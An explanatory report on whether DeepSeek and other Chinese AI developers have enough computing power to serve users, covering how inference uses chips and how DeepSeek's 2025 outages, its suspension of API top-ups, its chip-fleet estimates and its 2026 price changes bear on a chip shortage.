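# Evidence that Chinese AI developers lack the computing power to serve their users

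## How an AI service runs out of capacity

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI develop large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, and sell access to them. The public uses these models through apps and websites. Software developers use them through an API, which lets their own programs send requests to a model, and pay for the amount of text it processes. In both cases, the models run on specialised chips in data centres. Several of these companies have at times had too little computing power to meet demand since early 2025, when DeepSeek suspended top-ups, the prepayments that fund a developer's API account. By April 2026, major Chinese model developers and cloud companies were slowing their services, rationing access and raising prices, according to Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026).

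An AI provider has a capacity shortage whenever peak demand exceeds what it can serve at acceptable speed. It has a chip shortage only if it cannot obtain enough suitable chips at a workable price. A chip shortage can cause a capacity shortage, and US export controls are an obvious possible cause in China because they restrict sales of advanced AI chips there. A capacity shortage can also result from a rush of new users, immature software, or a decision to use the chips for something else. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how chips process a user's request.

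### From prompt to answer

Developers first train a model, which sets its parameters, and then run it for users, which is called inference or serving. A model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three-quarters of an English word.

Serving a request has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel, and large matrix multiplications keep its arithmetic units busy. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and for every token it must fetch the model's parameters and the stored state of the conversation from memory again. Decode speed therefore depends on how fast memory delivers data (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026, *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*). Because the arithmetic units are idle for much of this phase, a chip's advertised computing speed overstates what it can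 deliver during decode (discussed at length in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026).

Engineers recover some of that idle time by batching. The chip fetches the parameters once and uses them to write the next token of many users' answers. A bigger batch produces more tokens per chip, but each user waits longer for each token. In one configuration from *InferenceX Articles*, a collection of benchmarks by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the chip's total throughput from about 5,900 to 200. The number of users a chip can serve therefore depends on how slow an answer is allowed to be.

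Memory sets a second limit on the batch. To avoid recomputing the conversation at every step, the chip keeps intermediate results for each token so far in a key-value (KV) cache. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, Anwar and Keshvadi calculate that a prompt of 4,096 tokens, about 3,000 words, occupies 512 MiB. On a chip with 24 GB of memory, the model itself takes up about 16 GB, leaving room for at most 15 such prompts. The largest model in the same family needs about 500 KB per token, according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026), which comes to tens of gigabytes for a long input. Once memory is full, the next user has to wait, even if the chip could handle more computation.

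### Why some users cost far more than others

A short chat uses little of any of this, but longer inputs quickly reduce how many requests a chip can handle. In LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro*, engineers tuned one of DeepSeek's largest models for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. With 4,000-token inputs, each chip handled 32 requests at once and generated 703 tokens per second in total. With million-token inputs, the same chip and software had room for four requests and generated 177 tokens per second.

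Reasoning models also lengthen the output. They write out long intermediate working before the answer, and the chip has to produce every token of it in the slow decode phase. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ServeGen*, analysed 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba's cloud service and found that in traffic to DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, the working could average four times the length of the answer. A forum post that draws on the same data, *Structural GPU waste in DeepSeek-R1 inference anyone else measuring this*, gives an average of 2,073 output tokens per request for R1 against 82 for a general-purpose model of 14 billion parameters. The post is a weak source, and the two models had different customers with different tasks, but the gap is 25-fold, so R1's outputs would still be longer even if the figures were well off.

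Coding agents let a model carry out a task in many steps, reading files and running commands as it goes. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers and found that a single user request triggered 8.8 model calls on average. The median call contained about 119,000 tokens of history and 875 new tokens, and the model wrote 214 tokens in reply. Because every call sends the history again, total input grows with roughly the square of the number of steps, as *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes. For example, if each step added 1,000 tokens, ten steps would involve 55,000 tokens of input and a hundred steps would involve about 5 million.

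Providers avoid most of that rereading by keeping the KV cache between steps. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, 95.7% of input tokens came from a cache. But the cache takes up memory. Chang and colleagues measured up to 11 GB for a single session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on a large DeepSeek model, and *CacheWise* (2026) found that the cache grows with each turn and stays in memory until the session ends. When a developer stops to read or think, the provider can either keep the cache, though the developer may not come back, or clear it and process the history again if they do. In the TraceLab data, lost caches caused 3.8 times as much prompt processing as new text did.

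User numbers are a poor guide to load. A provider can run short of capacity without gaining users if its existing users move from chatting to running agents, which takes more computing power.

### How many chips a service needs

A rough relation ties these quantities together:

**chips needed = peak tokens per second ÷ (tokens per second per chip × usable share)**

The usable share is the fraction of the chips' output that the provider can count on after leaving room for bursts, breakdowns and uneven load. Suppose users want 1,000,000 tokens per second at peak, each chip produces 2,000, and the usable share is 0.8. The service then needs 1,000,000 ÷ (2,000 × 0.8) = 625 chips. If demand triples, it needs 1,875.

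Throughput per chip matters just as much. In the LMSYS tests, software changes raised the H20's throughput at the 4,000-token length from 320 tokens per second to 703. A gain of that size would cut the number of chips needed from 625 to about 285. Based on the proportions LMSYS measured, a complete switch from short inputs to million-token ones would raise the number to about 2,500, even if total output stayed the same.

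The figure of 2,000 tokens per second per chip is close to what DeepSeek reported for machines busy writing answers, which was 14,800 output tokens per second for each machine of eight Nvidia H800 chips, or 1,850 per chip. But a service also needs chips to read prompts. The *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) gives totals for one day in February 2025: 168 billion output tokens from an average of 226.75 machines, or about 1,070 tokens per second for each chip in the service. Output per chip also depends on the speed a provider promises its users. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, a chip from the same Nvidia generation processed 982 tokens per second, prompts included, when each user received 50 per second, and 2,965 at its peak. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* applies a more detailed version of this arithmetic to the world's stock of AI chips, with separate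 models for reading prompts (prefill) and writing answers (decode). Estimates that apply the simple relation to a real company are likely to be wrong by a factor of about two.

The relation uses peak demand because a provider cannot generate tokens at night and store them to sell in the afternoon. Xiang and colleagues found that load on Alibaba's service peaked in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning. Some peaks come from very few customers. For one of the models they studied, 29 of 2,412 customers sent 90% of the requests. DeepSeek used 278 machines at the busiest point of the February day, about a fifth more than the average. It moves machines to research and training when the load drops at night.

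As for the usable share, Anwar and Keshvadi's experiment shows why nobody plans to run at 100%. They sent the same stream of requests to two serving programs on the same type of chip. One kept up. The other completed 4.4% fewer requests per second, and its median wait for a first token was about 12 times as long, because its backlog kept growing for as long as requests kept arriving. By their formula, the request in the middle of a busy period waits an extra

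shortfall ÷ (1 − shortfall) × half the length of the period.

For a 4.4% shortfall, the formula gives a wait of about 14 seconds in a ten-minute test and 83 seconds in a busy hour. It overestimated the measured waits by a factor of 1.6 on average, because users of a slow system send their follow-up requests later. Still, it explains why a service can seem to work well one week and fail the next after modest growth.

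### What a provider does when demand exceeds capacity

Any deliberate limit on use is a form of rationing. Some forms are easier to see than others, and some are stronger evidence of a shortage of computing power.

The simplest way to handle a shortage of capacity is to make everyone wait. In January 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noticed that DeepSeek set no limit on API requests and only warned that replies might take time under heavy traffic. To users, such a service seems slow but not broken. According to DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation*, as it stood in November 2026, the server sends blank lines or similar filler to keep the connection open while a request waits, and closes the connection if the model has not started processing the request after ten minutes.

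A provider can also refuse requests outright, and the error code can indicate why. DeepSeek's *错误码* ("error codes") lists 503 for an overloaded server and 429 for a customer who has exceeded a limit. A run of 503s is therefore direct evidence of a capacity shortage, but a 429 may result only from the customer's own usage.

Caps on use are similarly ambiguous evidence of a shortage, because every provider needs some cap to stop one customer from crowding out the rest. DeepSeek allows each account 500 simultaneous requests to its V4-Pro model, but it invites customers to apply for more at no extra charge, so the cap alone is weak evidence. SiliconFlow, a company that hosts other developers' models, limited users of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 to 30 requests an hour and reserved the right to adjust the limit with traffic and load. A cap that tightens suddenly, or only at busy hours, is better evidence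 of a shortage.

A company can protect service for existing customers by halting sales to new ones, who see a "sold out" notice or a payment button that does not work. Caixin reported that in April 2026 Alibaba Cloud halted sales of its basic coding plan, a subscription that gives programmers a set amount of use for a fixed price. A sales halt is fairly persuasive evidence of a capacity shortage because the company gives up revenue, unless the plan was losing money on each subscriber.

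Higher prices also reduce demand, but a company may raise them simply because it can. A surcharge that applies only in the afternoon is clearer evidence of a shortage.

Finally, the provider can offer a smaller model, shorter reasoning or fewer features. Caixin reported that ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant over the 2026 Spring Festival to save chips. An unannounced switch to a smaller model is the hardest form of rationing to detect from outside, because users see only somewhat worse answers.

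### Four explanations and what each predicts

None of these measures reveals why capacity fell short. The candidate explanations do, however, predict different patterns over time.

| Explanation | How long the shortage lasts | When in the day it bites | Whether it recurs | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand surge | Days to weeks | Peak hours first; all day if the surge is very large | With each popular launch or holiday | Interest fades, or the provider adds chips |
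| Chip shortage | Months or years | Peak hours, then more of the day as demand grows | Whenever demand outgrows a nearly fixed stock | New chips arrive, or higher prices hold demand down |
| Engineering limits | Days to weeks | Any hour, even at moderate load | With each new model or type of chip | Better software on the same chips |
| Choice to use chips for something else | As long as the competing project runs | Any hour, following the project's schedule | With each large training run | The project finishes, or managers change priorities |

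The best-documented of these points is that engineering limits are short-lived. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in 2026, AMD's chips ran it badly, but SemiAnalysis found that software work had improved performance more than 100-fold by day 26. Engineering limits therefore wouldn't explain why a provider was still rationing the same model on the same chips six months after launch.

The time of day when a service has trouble is a limited guide to the cause. Trouble that starts in the afternoon and eases at night is equally consistent with a surge in demand and a shortage of chips. It also fits a provider choosing to reserve a fixed block of chips for training around the clock. Trouble at three in the morning is more informative, because user demand is low then and something else must be occupying the chips or breaking the service.

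How long the rationing lasts is stronger evidence. A company that can buy or rent chips freely should get past a surge in about the time it takes to have them delivered and installed. If rationing continues for many months while demand stays high, the company either cannot get enough chips or has decided that more are not worth their price. Even proof of a chip shortage does not establish what caused it. Caixin pointed both to the limits on Chinese purchases of Nvidia's chips and to a worldwide lack of manufacturing capacity, which would have reduced supply for buyers in any country.

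These explanations can also combine, because some raise the number of chips a service needs and others reduce the number it has available. The service that needed 625 chips might own 1,500 and be using 500 of them for training. If it launches a new model, demand triples, and the untuned software runs at half speed, it needs 3,750 chips and has 1,000 available. Fixing the software would reduce the need to 1,875 and ending the training run would free all 1,500 chips, but the service would still be 375 short. Its managers could truthfully blame the launch, the software, the training run or the lack of chips.

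## DeepSeek's outages and suspended top-ups in early 2025

DeepSeek, a research company owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, when its phone app was less than two weeks old. *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), estimates that the company had about 150 employees at the time. By 27 January the app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Three weeks after its launch, the app had 21 million active users, according to a count by the tracking site Aicpb.com, cited in Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Ends Promotional API Pricing Amidst Demand Surge*.

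### Outages and limits on registration

The service began to fail just as the app reached the top of the charts. Shortly before 11 p.m. Beijing time on 26 January, the website and the API both went down for 41 minutes, according to IsDown's *Outage in DeepSeek* (2025), part of an archive of companies' status pages. (IsDown's timestamps appear to be in UTC, since they line up to within minutes with DeepSeek's own log. Beijing is eight hours ahead.)

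The outages were worse the next day. The API failed at 10:55, about an hour after users began reporting "high traffic" messages. R1 was answering again by 11:32, but DeepSeek did not restore V3, its general-purpose model, until 14:21, according to IsDown. IsDown also recorded a later incident of about two hours, which affected the website and the API until 16:43, and about an hour in the evening when users could neither log in nor sign up.

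One minute after closing that incident, DeepSeek opened another for "degraded performance", which stayed open for twelve days. At 00:19 on 28 January, DeepSeek (2025) added an explanation in English and Chinese. The English version read: "Due to large-scale malicious attacks on DeepSeek's services, we are temporarily limiting registrations". The Chinese version also blamed attacks, but warned only that registration might be busy and asked people to try again. Existing users could still log in. DeepSeek did not answer questions about who was behind the attacks, according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*.

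For a time, DeepSeek accepted new users only if they had a mainland Chinese phone number, though it's not clear for how long. The Digital Insider's *DeepSeek restricts sign-ups amid ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* describes the restriction but says sign-ups had already reopened, with a warning about delays. On 6 February, Landi (2025), in *DeepSeek reopens new user sign-ups despite ongoing security concerns*, found that the warning banner was gone and registration worked normally.

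DeepSeek posted fixes on 31 January and 1 February and declared the incident over at 14:49 on 8 February. Three minutes later it opened a new incident, which stayed open until the morning of 26 February. This time it did not mention attacks, and its only explanation, preserved by IsDown, was "We are working hard to optimize the system".

### The top-up suspension

On 6 February DeepSeek stopped developers from adding credit to their API accounts. Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand* quotes the English notice: "Due to current server resource constraints, we have temporarily suspended API service recharges". DeepSeek said it wanted to avoid disrupting customers' operations and that they could still spend their existing balances. Ning (2025), in *DeepSeek Halts API Service*, found the top-up button greyed out and translated the Chinese notice as "server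 resources are tight". Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* reports that high traffic had by then caused two weeks of server trouble.

Suspending top-ups reduces load only gradually, because customers with credit can keep sending requests. It limits future paid use to the balances already in accounts and keeps out new customers who have no balance. A company that expected its problem to pass in a day or two would have little reason to suspend top-ups.

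Two days later, DeepSeek raised the price of V3. For developers paying in yuan, a million tokens of output went from 2 yuan to 8, and a million tokens of new input from 1 yuan to 2 (TechNode, 2025). DeepSeek (2024) had listed the new prices when it launched V3 on 26 December 2024, almost four weeks before R1 came out, and had said the introductory price would end on 8 February. The dates therefore don't support Silicon UK's explanation that the surge in demand caused the rise. The increase may have held back some demand, but it is not evidence of a shortage.

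DeepSeek reopened top-ups on 25 February, after 19 days. A representative warned in a company WeChat group that server resources would remain constrained during the daytime, according to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times. The next day, DeepSeek cut prices between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time by half for V3 and by three-quarters for R1. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Slashes Off-Peak Prices to Balance Out AI Demand* (2025) described the aim as reducing spikes in demand. According to TMTPost (2025), DeepSeek said it wanted to encourage customers to use the quiet hours.

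Those hours are quiet only in Asia. As techpartner.news' *DeepSeek cuts off-peak pricing for developers by up to 75%* pointed out, the window covers daytime in Europe and the United States. In New York it ran from 11:30 a.m. to 7:30 p.m. If DeepSeek had spare capacity through the American afternoon, then users in China and nearby time zones must have been setting its peak, for all the attention it was getting abroad. (DeepSeek returned to time-of-day pricing in August 2026, this time with a steep increase for peak hours, as Fortune (2026) reported.)

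### How many chips the service used

Few AI companies have said how many chips they use to serve their customers, but DeepSeek did in *Day 6*, a technical note from around 1 March 2025. According to the note, DeepSeek's website, app and API together took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion in the 24 hours from noon on 27 February. Each server of eight H800 chips processed an average of about 73,700 tokens per second when reading prompts and 14,800 when writing answers.

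These figures are enough to work out the size of the fleet. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

- **Reading:** 608 billion ÷ 86,400 = 7.04 million tokens per second. At 73,700 per server, that takes 95.5 servers.
- **Writing:** 168 billion ÷ 86,400 = 1.94 million tokens per second. At 14,800 per server, that takes 131.4 servers.
- **Total:** about 227 servers, or roughly 1,815 chips.

This agrees with DeepSeek's reported average of 226.75 servers, or 1,814 chips. The peak of 278 servers comes to 2,224 chips. DeepSeek's cost estimate also matches the average, since renting 1,814 chips for 24 hours at an assumed $2 per chip per hour comes to the $87,072 it reports.

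The close match shows that the figures are consistent with each other, but it does not verify them, because DeepSeek probably calculated the speed per server from the same totals. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a more useful, outside test, which rebuilt the serving system on 12 servers of eight H100s. The H100 has the same computing power as the H800 but faster links between chips. With 2,000-token prompts, each server averaged 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second. At those speeds, DeepSeek's traffic would have needed about 222 servers, or about 146 if reused input needed no processing. A test under steady load should process more tokens per server than a live service with longer conversations and uneven traffic, so DeepSeek's claim to have served everyone on about 227 servers is believable.

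Caching and slow output kept the fleet that small. More than half of the input, 342 billion tokens, came from a cache. Without it, processing the input would have taken about 218 servers instead of 95, and the whole service about 350. Answers arrived at an average of 20 to 22 tokens per second, although DeepSeek had advertised 60 when it launched V3 two months earlier. Slower output allows bigger batches, so some of the shortage probably reached users as slower answers. However, the 60 may have been a best case, and DeepSeek gives no breakdown by model.

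The note describes DeepSeek's service after it had partly recovered, when top-ups had been open for two days and off-peak discounts had just begun. It doesn't include how many requests DeepSeek was turning away earlier in the month, or how many servers it was using then. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025). By the note's figures, that is nearly as many chips as DeepSeek used to serve all its users worldwide at the busiest hour.

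### How many chips DeepSeek had

The serving fleet was only part of what DeepSeek and High-Flyer owned. Because DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night, on average 51 of the 278 servers used at peak, or about 410 chips, were free for other work. The number of additional chips that never served users is much harder to establish.

In the most detailed estimate, published on 31 January 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, with many H20s on order. Nvidia made the H800 and H20 for China to comply with US export rules. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips, kept them in several places, and used them for both trading and AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, had put the number at 50,000 H100s in a television interview, but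 heise online's *DeepSeek* suggests that this may have been a mix-up between the H100 and the whole Hopper family.

| Source | Chips | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, citing the Financial Times | More than 10,000 A100s | High-Flyer's purchases by mid-2022 |
| Zhou, Ma and colleagues | 2,048 H800s | The cluster that trained V3 |
| DeepSeek | 2,224 H800s | Peak serving fleet, 27–28 February 2025 |
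| Patel and colleagues | About 50,000 Hopper chips | Everything open to DeepSeek and High-Flyer, with some H20s perhaps still on order |
| Wang, via heise online | 50,000 H100s | DeepSeek's total |

The figure of 50,000 chips has appeared in many places, but the repetition adds little evidence because CSIS and heise online both took it from SemiAnalysis. According to CSIS, SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources. CSIS breaks the total down into 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, and lists a further 10,000 older A100s. SemiAnalysis itself is less precise about the H20s, and chips that have been ordered may not be in use yet.

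DeepSeek's silence about H100s doesn't show whether it has any. The H100 has never been legal to sell to China, so a company that had obtained some would have a reason to hide them, as CSIS notes. CSIS also cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who argued that much of DeepSeek's engineering makes sense only for chips with slow links between them, such as the H800. This is good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s heavily, but it doesn't rule out a stock of other chips.

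DeepSeek wrote in its own note that it served V3 and R1 entirely on H800s, which fits poorly with the larger estimates. Patel and colleagues themselves point out that the H20's larger and faster memory makes it well suited to serving. If DeepSeek had tens of thousands of working H20s, it is odd that it used none of them for its customers in a month when it was refusing top-ups. The H20s may not have arrived, High-Flyer may have needed them, or the estimate may have been too high.

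DeepSeek wrote in the note that it ran its service across "all nodes", meaning all servers, during the daytime peak. Read literally, this would make the 2,224 chips its entire modern stock. The phrase more likely refers to the servers set aside for this system, because otherwise DeepSeek would have had almost no chips left for research. The chips freed at night provided about 9,800 chip-hours a day, so repeating V3's training, which took 2.788 million chip-hours, would have taken more than nine months. DeepSeek's job advertisements, which Patel and colleagues cite, also promised staff access to tens of thousands of chips.

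The number of Hopper chips available to DeepSeek in February 2025 is uncertain by a factor of more than ten. At peak, its service used 22% of them if it had 10,000 H800s, or about 4% if it had 50,000 working Hopper chips.

### Attack, fame or a shortage of chips

The attacks were real, and *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), by the Chinese security company NSFOCUS, gives the times of several. These were denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a server with junk traffic. Three hit the API's address, at 15:33 on 25 January, 13:12 on 26 January and 18:09 on 27 January, and lasted 35 minutes on average. But none of them coincides with an outage in DeepSeek's records. The failure of 26 January came almost ten hours after that day's attack, and on 27 January the API had already gone down and recovered before the attack began. The long V3 failure that morning doesn't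 look like the result of such an attack either. Junk traffic aimed at a shared address should have cut off both models, yet R1 worked for almost three hours while V3 was down.

DeepSeek's explanation is more convincing for the night of 27 January, when it restricted registration. XLab, another Chinese security firm, told the Global Times that attackers had switched that day to requests that imitate ordinary users and are much harder to filter out. These attacks affected registration, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025). Blocking new accounts was then a sensible defence, because attackers without a valid account cannot make requests that use up a service's resources, as Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group told Landi. But the restriction would also keep out a crowd of genuine new users, so it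 is just as consistent with an overload.

Attacks explain very little of what happened in February. DeepSeek said it suspended top-ups because server resources were limited, and it expected its servers to remain strained during the day after top-ups reopened. Attackers have no reason to favor Chinese working hours, and XLab recorded the peak of the 28 January attacks between 3 and 4 a.m.

Landi also reports a suggestion by Bill Conner, the head of the software company Jitterbit, that DeepSeek had restricted registration to Chinese phone numbers to avoid foreign regulators. Conner offered no evidence beyond the timing. But when DeepSeek let foreigners register again, Italy had blocked the app, Australia had banned it from government devices and American politicians were considering similar steps. A company trying to avoid regulators would have kept the restriction. Conner also said that rapid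 growth might be straining the infrastructure.

Sudden fame explains far more, including why trouble began within a week of the R1 release, why users saw messages about high traffic before the first long outage, and why capacity was tightest in the Chinese daytime. It also fits the eventual recovery, because DeepSeek had published its models' parameters, and by early February people could use the models through the cloud businesses of Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. Better software helped as well. *DeepSeek时隔近3周 重启API充值服务*, the Malaysian Chinese newspaper Kwong Wah's report on the reopening of top-ups, credits the improvement to engineers who were reworking the system to support more users with fewer resources. It also quotes a person close to the company, who conceded that resources had probably been insufficient.

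A surge in demand explains why DeepSeek needed more chips, but not why it refused paying customers for 19 days instead of finding some. By DeepSeek's own figures, charging R1's full price for all of the 27–28 February traffic would have earned it $562,027, more than six times what it assumed the chips cost. Even V3's lower price would have brought in about $281,000, or 3.2 times the cost. Actual revenue was much lower, mainly because the app and website were free. But the suspension shut out customers who paid, so renting more chips for them at $2 an hour would have been an easy decision.

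One possible reason is that DeepSeek couldn't get the chips. The United States had blocked further sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, so DeepSeek could not order more of the chip its service ran on. The $2 rent is DeepSeek's own assumption and doesn't prove that anyone had H800s to rent out. DeepSeek could still legally buy H20s, but 19 days is a short time to receive, install and test a large order of any chip, so a shortage of that length would have been likely even without export controls.

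DeepSeek may instead have had enough chips but preferred to use them for research, as Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Debrief*, a SemiAnalysis article from July. They found that in May DeepSeek still made users wait many seconds for the first word of an answer and accepted shorter inputs than most other companies hosting R1. They saw this as a deliberate policy of serving the public with as few chips as possible, because the company had little interest in making money from users. If DeepSeek had the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis attributes to it, moving another 1,000 to the service would have raised peak capacity by 45% and left more than two-thirds of the total for other work.

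Their evidence is how the service behaved, which would have been much the same if DeepSeek had very few chips. Both explanations could also be true. The same article argues that export controls had limited Chinese companies' ability to serve models at scale, which would make each chip given to users a greater loss to research. But China still had some capacity that February, since four of its largest technology companies had room to host DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres, according to Patel and colleagues, and there is no public record of whether it tried to rent space elsewhere.

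## DeepSeek's price changes and usage limits in 2026

DeepSeek's chatbot had never had a major outage longer than two hours until the night of 29 March 2026, according to *China’s DeepSeek AI chatbot suffers longest outage since viral rise* (Baptista, 2026). DeepSeek began investigating a failure of its website and app at 9:35 that evening. It briefly restored service after midnight, lost it again, and did not restore it for good until 10:33 the next morning, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Goes Out for 10 Hours Amid China’s AI Demand Surge* (2026).

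Almost 13 hours passed between the first failure and the final fix, but published figures for the outage are lower and vary widely. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI giant DeepSeek recovers from unexpected 12-hour crash* (2026) puts it at nearly 12 hours. IsDown gives 10.3 hours, which would mean counting from about 12:15 a.m., around the time of the second failure. Baptista's figure of 7 hours and 13 minutes covers only what DeepSeek classed as a "major outage", which must have begun at about 3:20 a.m.

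DeepSeek gave no reason at the time. Developers guessed that the cause was an update ahead of a new model, a change to the underlying systems, or a rush of users. A rush could have brought the service down on Sunday evening, but is unlikely to have kept it down until Monday morning, because most of its Chinese users were asleep for much of that time, so a technical failure is more likely. According to Xu (2026), in *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*, DeepSeek in August attributed the year's interruptions in general to an imbalance between the supply of computing power and demand for it, and to a system that was not resilient enough.

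### V4-Pro's price from April to August

DeepSeek released a preview of its long-delayed V4 model on 24 April. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while the smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion (AESOP Academy, 2026). DeepSeek warned from the start that it could serve only a limited amount of V4-Pro because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity" (Geo News, 2026). It expected throughput to remain a problem until the second half of the year, when Huawei would ship large numbers of its Ascend 950 supernodes, systems that join many AI chips together (Chow and Chen, in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*). DeepSeek said V4-Pro's price should then fall sharply.

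At launch, a million tokens of Pro output cost 24 yuan ($3.48), 12 times the price of Flash. Model size explains only part of that gap, since Pro uses 3.8 times as many parameters per token as Flash and has 5.6 times as many in total. The rest looks like a surcharge for scarce computing power, which would have steered customers towards Flash.

Within 24 hours, DeepSeek had cut Pro's output price to 6 yuan in an offer due to end on 5 May, according to BestHub's *DeepSeek V4 Slashes Prices by 75%*. DeepSeek later extended the offer to the end of May, and on 22 May it made the discount permanent (Zhang, in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*). DeepSeek did not say whether a better supply of Huawei chips was the reason.

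DeepSeek also cut the price of cached input for both models to a tenth of its launch level, as *How DeepSeek V4 Price Cuts Rewrite the Cost Model for AI Agents* (2026) describes. The two cuts together lowered Pro's cached input price from 1 yuan per million tokens to 0.025 yuan.

| Date in 2026 | What DeepSeek did | V4-Pro output, yuan per million tokens | V4-Flash output, yuan per million tokens |
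|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Launched the V4 preview | 24 | 2 |
| Within a day | Began a temporary discount on Pro | 6 | 2 |
| 22 May | Made the discount permanent | 6 | 2 |
| 29 June | Announced a peak surcharge for mid-July | 6, rising to 12 at peak | 2, rising to 4 at peak |
| 17 August | Brought in peak and off-peak prices | 13.5 off-peak, 27 at peak | 4.5 off-peak, 9 at peak |

The surcharge announced in June almost certainly never took effect. DeepSeek planned to double its prices from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. Beijing time, except for two hours at midday, but only after it released the official version of V4, which it expected to do in mid-July (TechNode, 2026). Xu and 财能圈's *DeepSeek产品部！1.3亿人免费用的AI变现模式参考* (2026), an online finance column, both describe the surcharge as already in place by 6 August. But DeepSeek did not release the official V4-Pro until 13 August, when it announced that it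 was "introducing peak and off-peak rates" (DeepSeek, 2026).

Prices from the weeks in between also show no surcharge. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the official version of Flash, which came out before Pro's, at the old flat price of $0.28. On 13 August Fortune gave Pro's current price as $0.87, the dollar equivalent of 6 yuan. Xu and the column probably mistook a planned surcharge for one that had taken effect.

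The peak prices took effect at midnight Beijing time on 17 August and were much higher than those in the June plan. TechNode reported that Pro output cost 27 yuan at peak times and 13.5 yuan at other times. Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* pointed out that the "permanent" discount had lasted less than three months. At peak times, Pro now cost more than it had at launch.

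The rise in output prices understates the increase for coding agents, because most of their input is cached. Pro's price for cached input rose 12-fold, from 0.025 yuan to 0.30 at peak. If all its history came from the cache, the median coding call in the TraceLab data cost about 0.007 yuan before the change and seven times as much, 0.049 yuan, at peak after it. DeepSeek announced the increase alongside its own coding tool, a rival to Anthropic's Claude Code (Constantin, 2026, in *DeepSeek price increase lands with a Claude Code rival*).

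In its June email to customers, which one of them reposted on a forum, DeepSeek said it wanted "to better allocate resources and improve service stability". In August it gave nearly the same reason, "to allocate resources more reasonably". DeepSeek did not mention Huawei or a lack of chips in either explanation.

By late October DeepSeek had made one small price cut. A new version of Flash cost $1.20 per million output tokens at peak, down from $1.32, while Pro stayed at $3.96, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The company also allowed each account 2,500 simultaneous requests to Flash, five times the cap for Pro.

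### Why cut the price of a scarce model?

A company that cannot meet demand has little reason to lower its price. If customers were already using all of DeepSeek's V4-Pro capacity at 24 yuan, the discount cut revenue from that capacity by three-quarters, and any extra demand could only lengthen the queue.

DeepSeek said it expected a lower price because of new supply. That could explain a price cut, but the discount came months before the Huawei systems were due. DeepSeek may have been willing to charge too little for a few months because it believed the chips were coming. But in August, during the half-year when Huawei was supposed to ship them in volume, DeepSeek more than quadrupled Pro's peak price. Either the new chips came late or in small numbers, or demand grew faster than the supply of chips.

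Efficiency helps to explain how DeepSeek could afford the cut. DeepSeek says that with a million tokens of input, V4-Pro uses about a quarter as much computation per token as its earlier model V3.2, and a tenth as much memory for the conversation. The column 财能圈 puts the gross margin of DeepSeek's API business at 82.9% for the first seven months of 2026, without naming a source. If that is roughly right, DeepSeek was still making money on paid requests at the discounted prices. However, DeepSeek already knew how efficient V4-Pro was when it set the model's price at eight times that of V3.2 on 24 April, so efficiency doesn't explain the timing of the cut.

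The speed of the cut is easier to explain as a response to customers and competitors. BestHub reports complaints about the launch price. At $3.48, Pro was only slightly cheaper than Moonshot AI's Kimi model at $4 (Fortune, 2026), and DeepSeek had made its name by being far cheaper than everyone else. By June, its Chinese rivals were also offering steep discounts in response to V4 (Jungco, 2026, in *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China’s AI Rivals to Slash Prices*).

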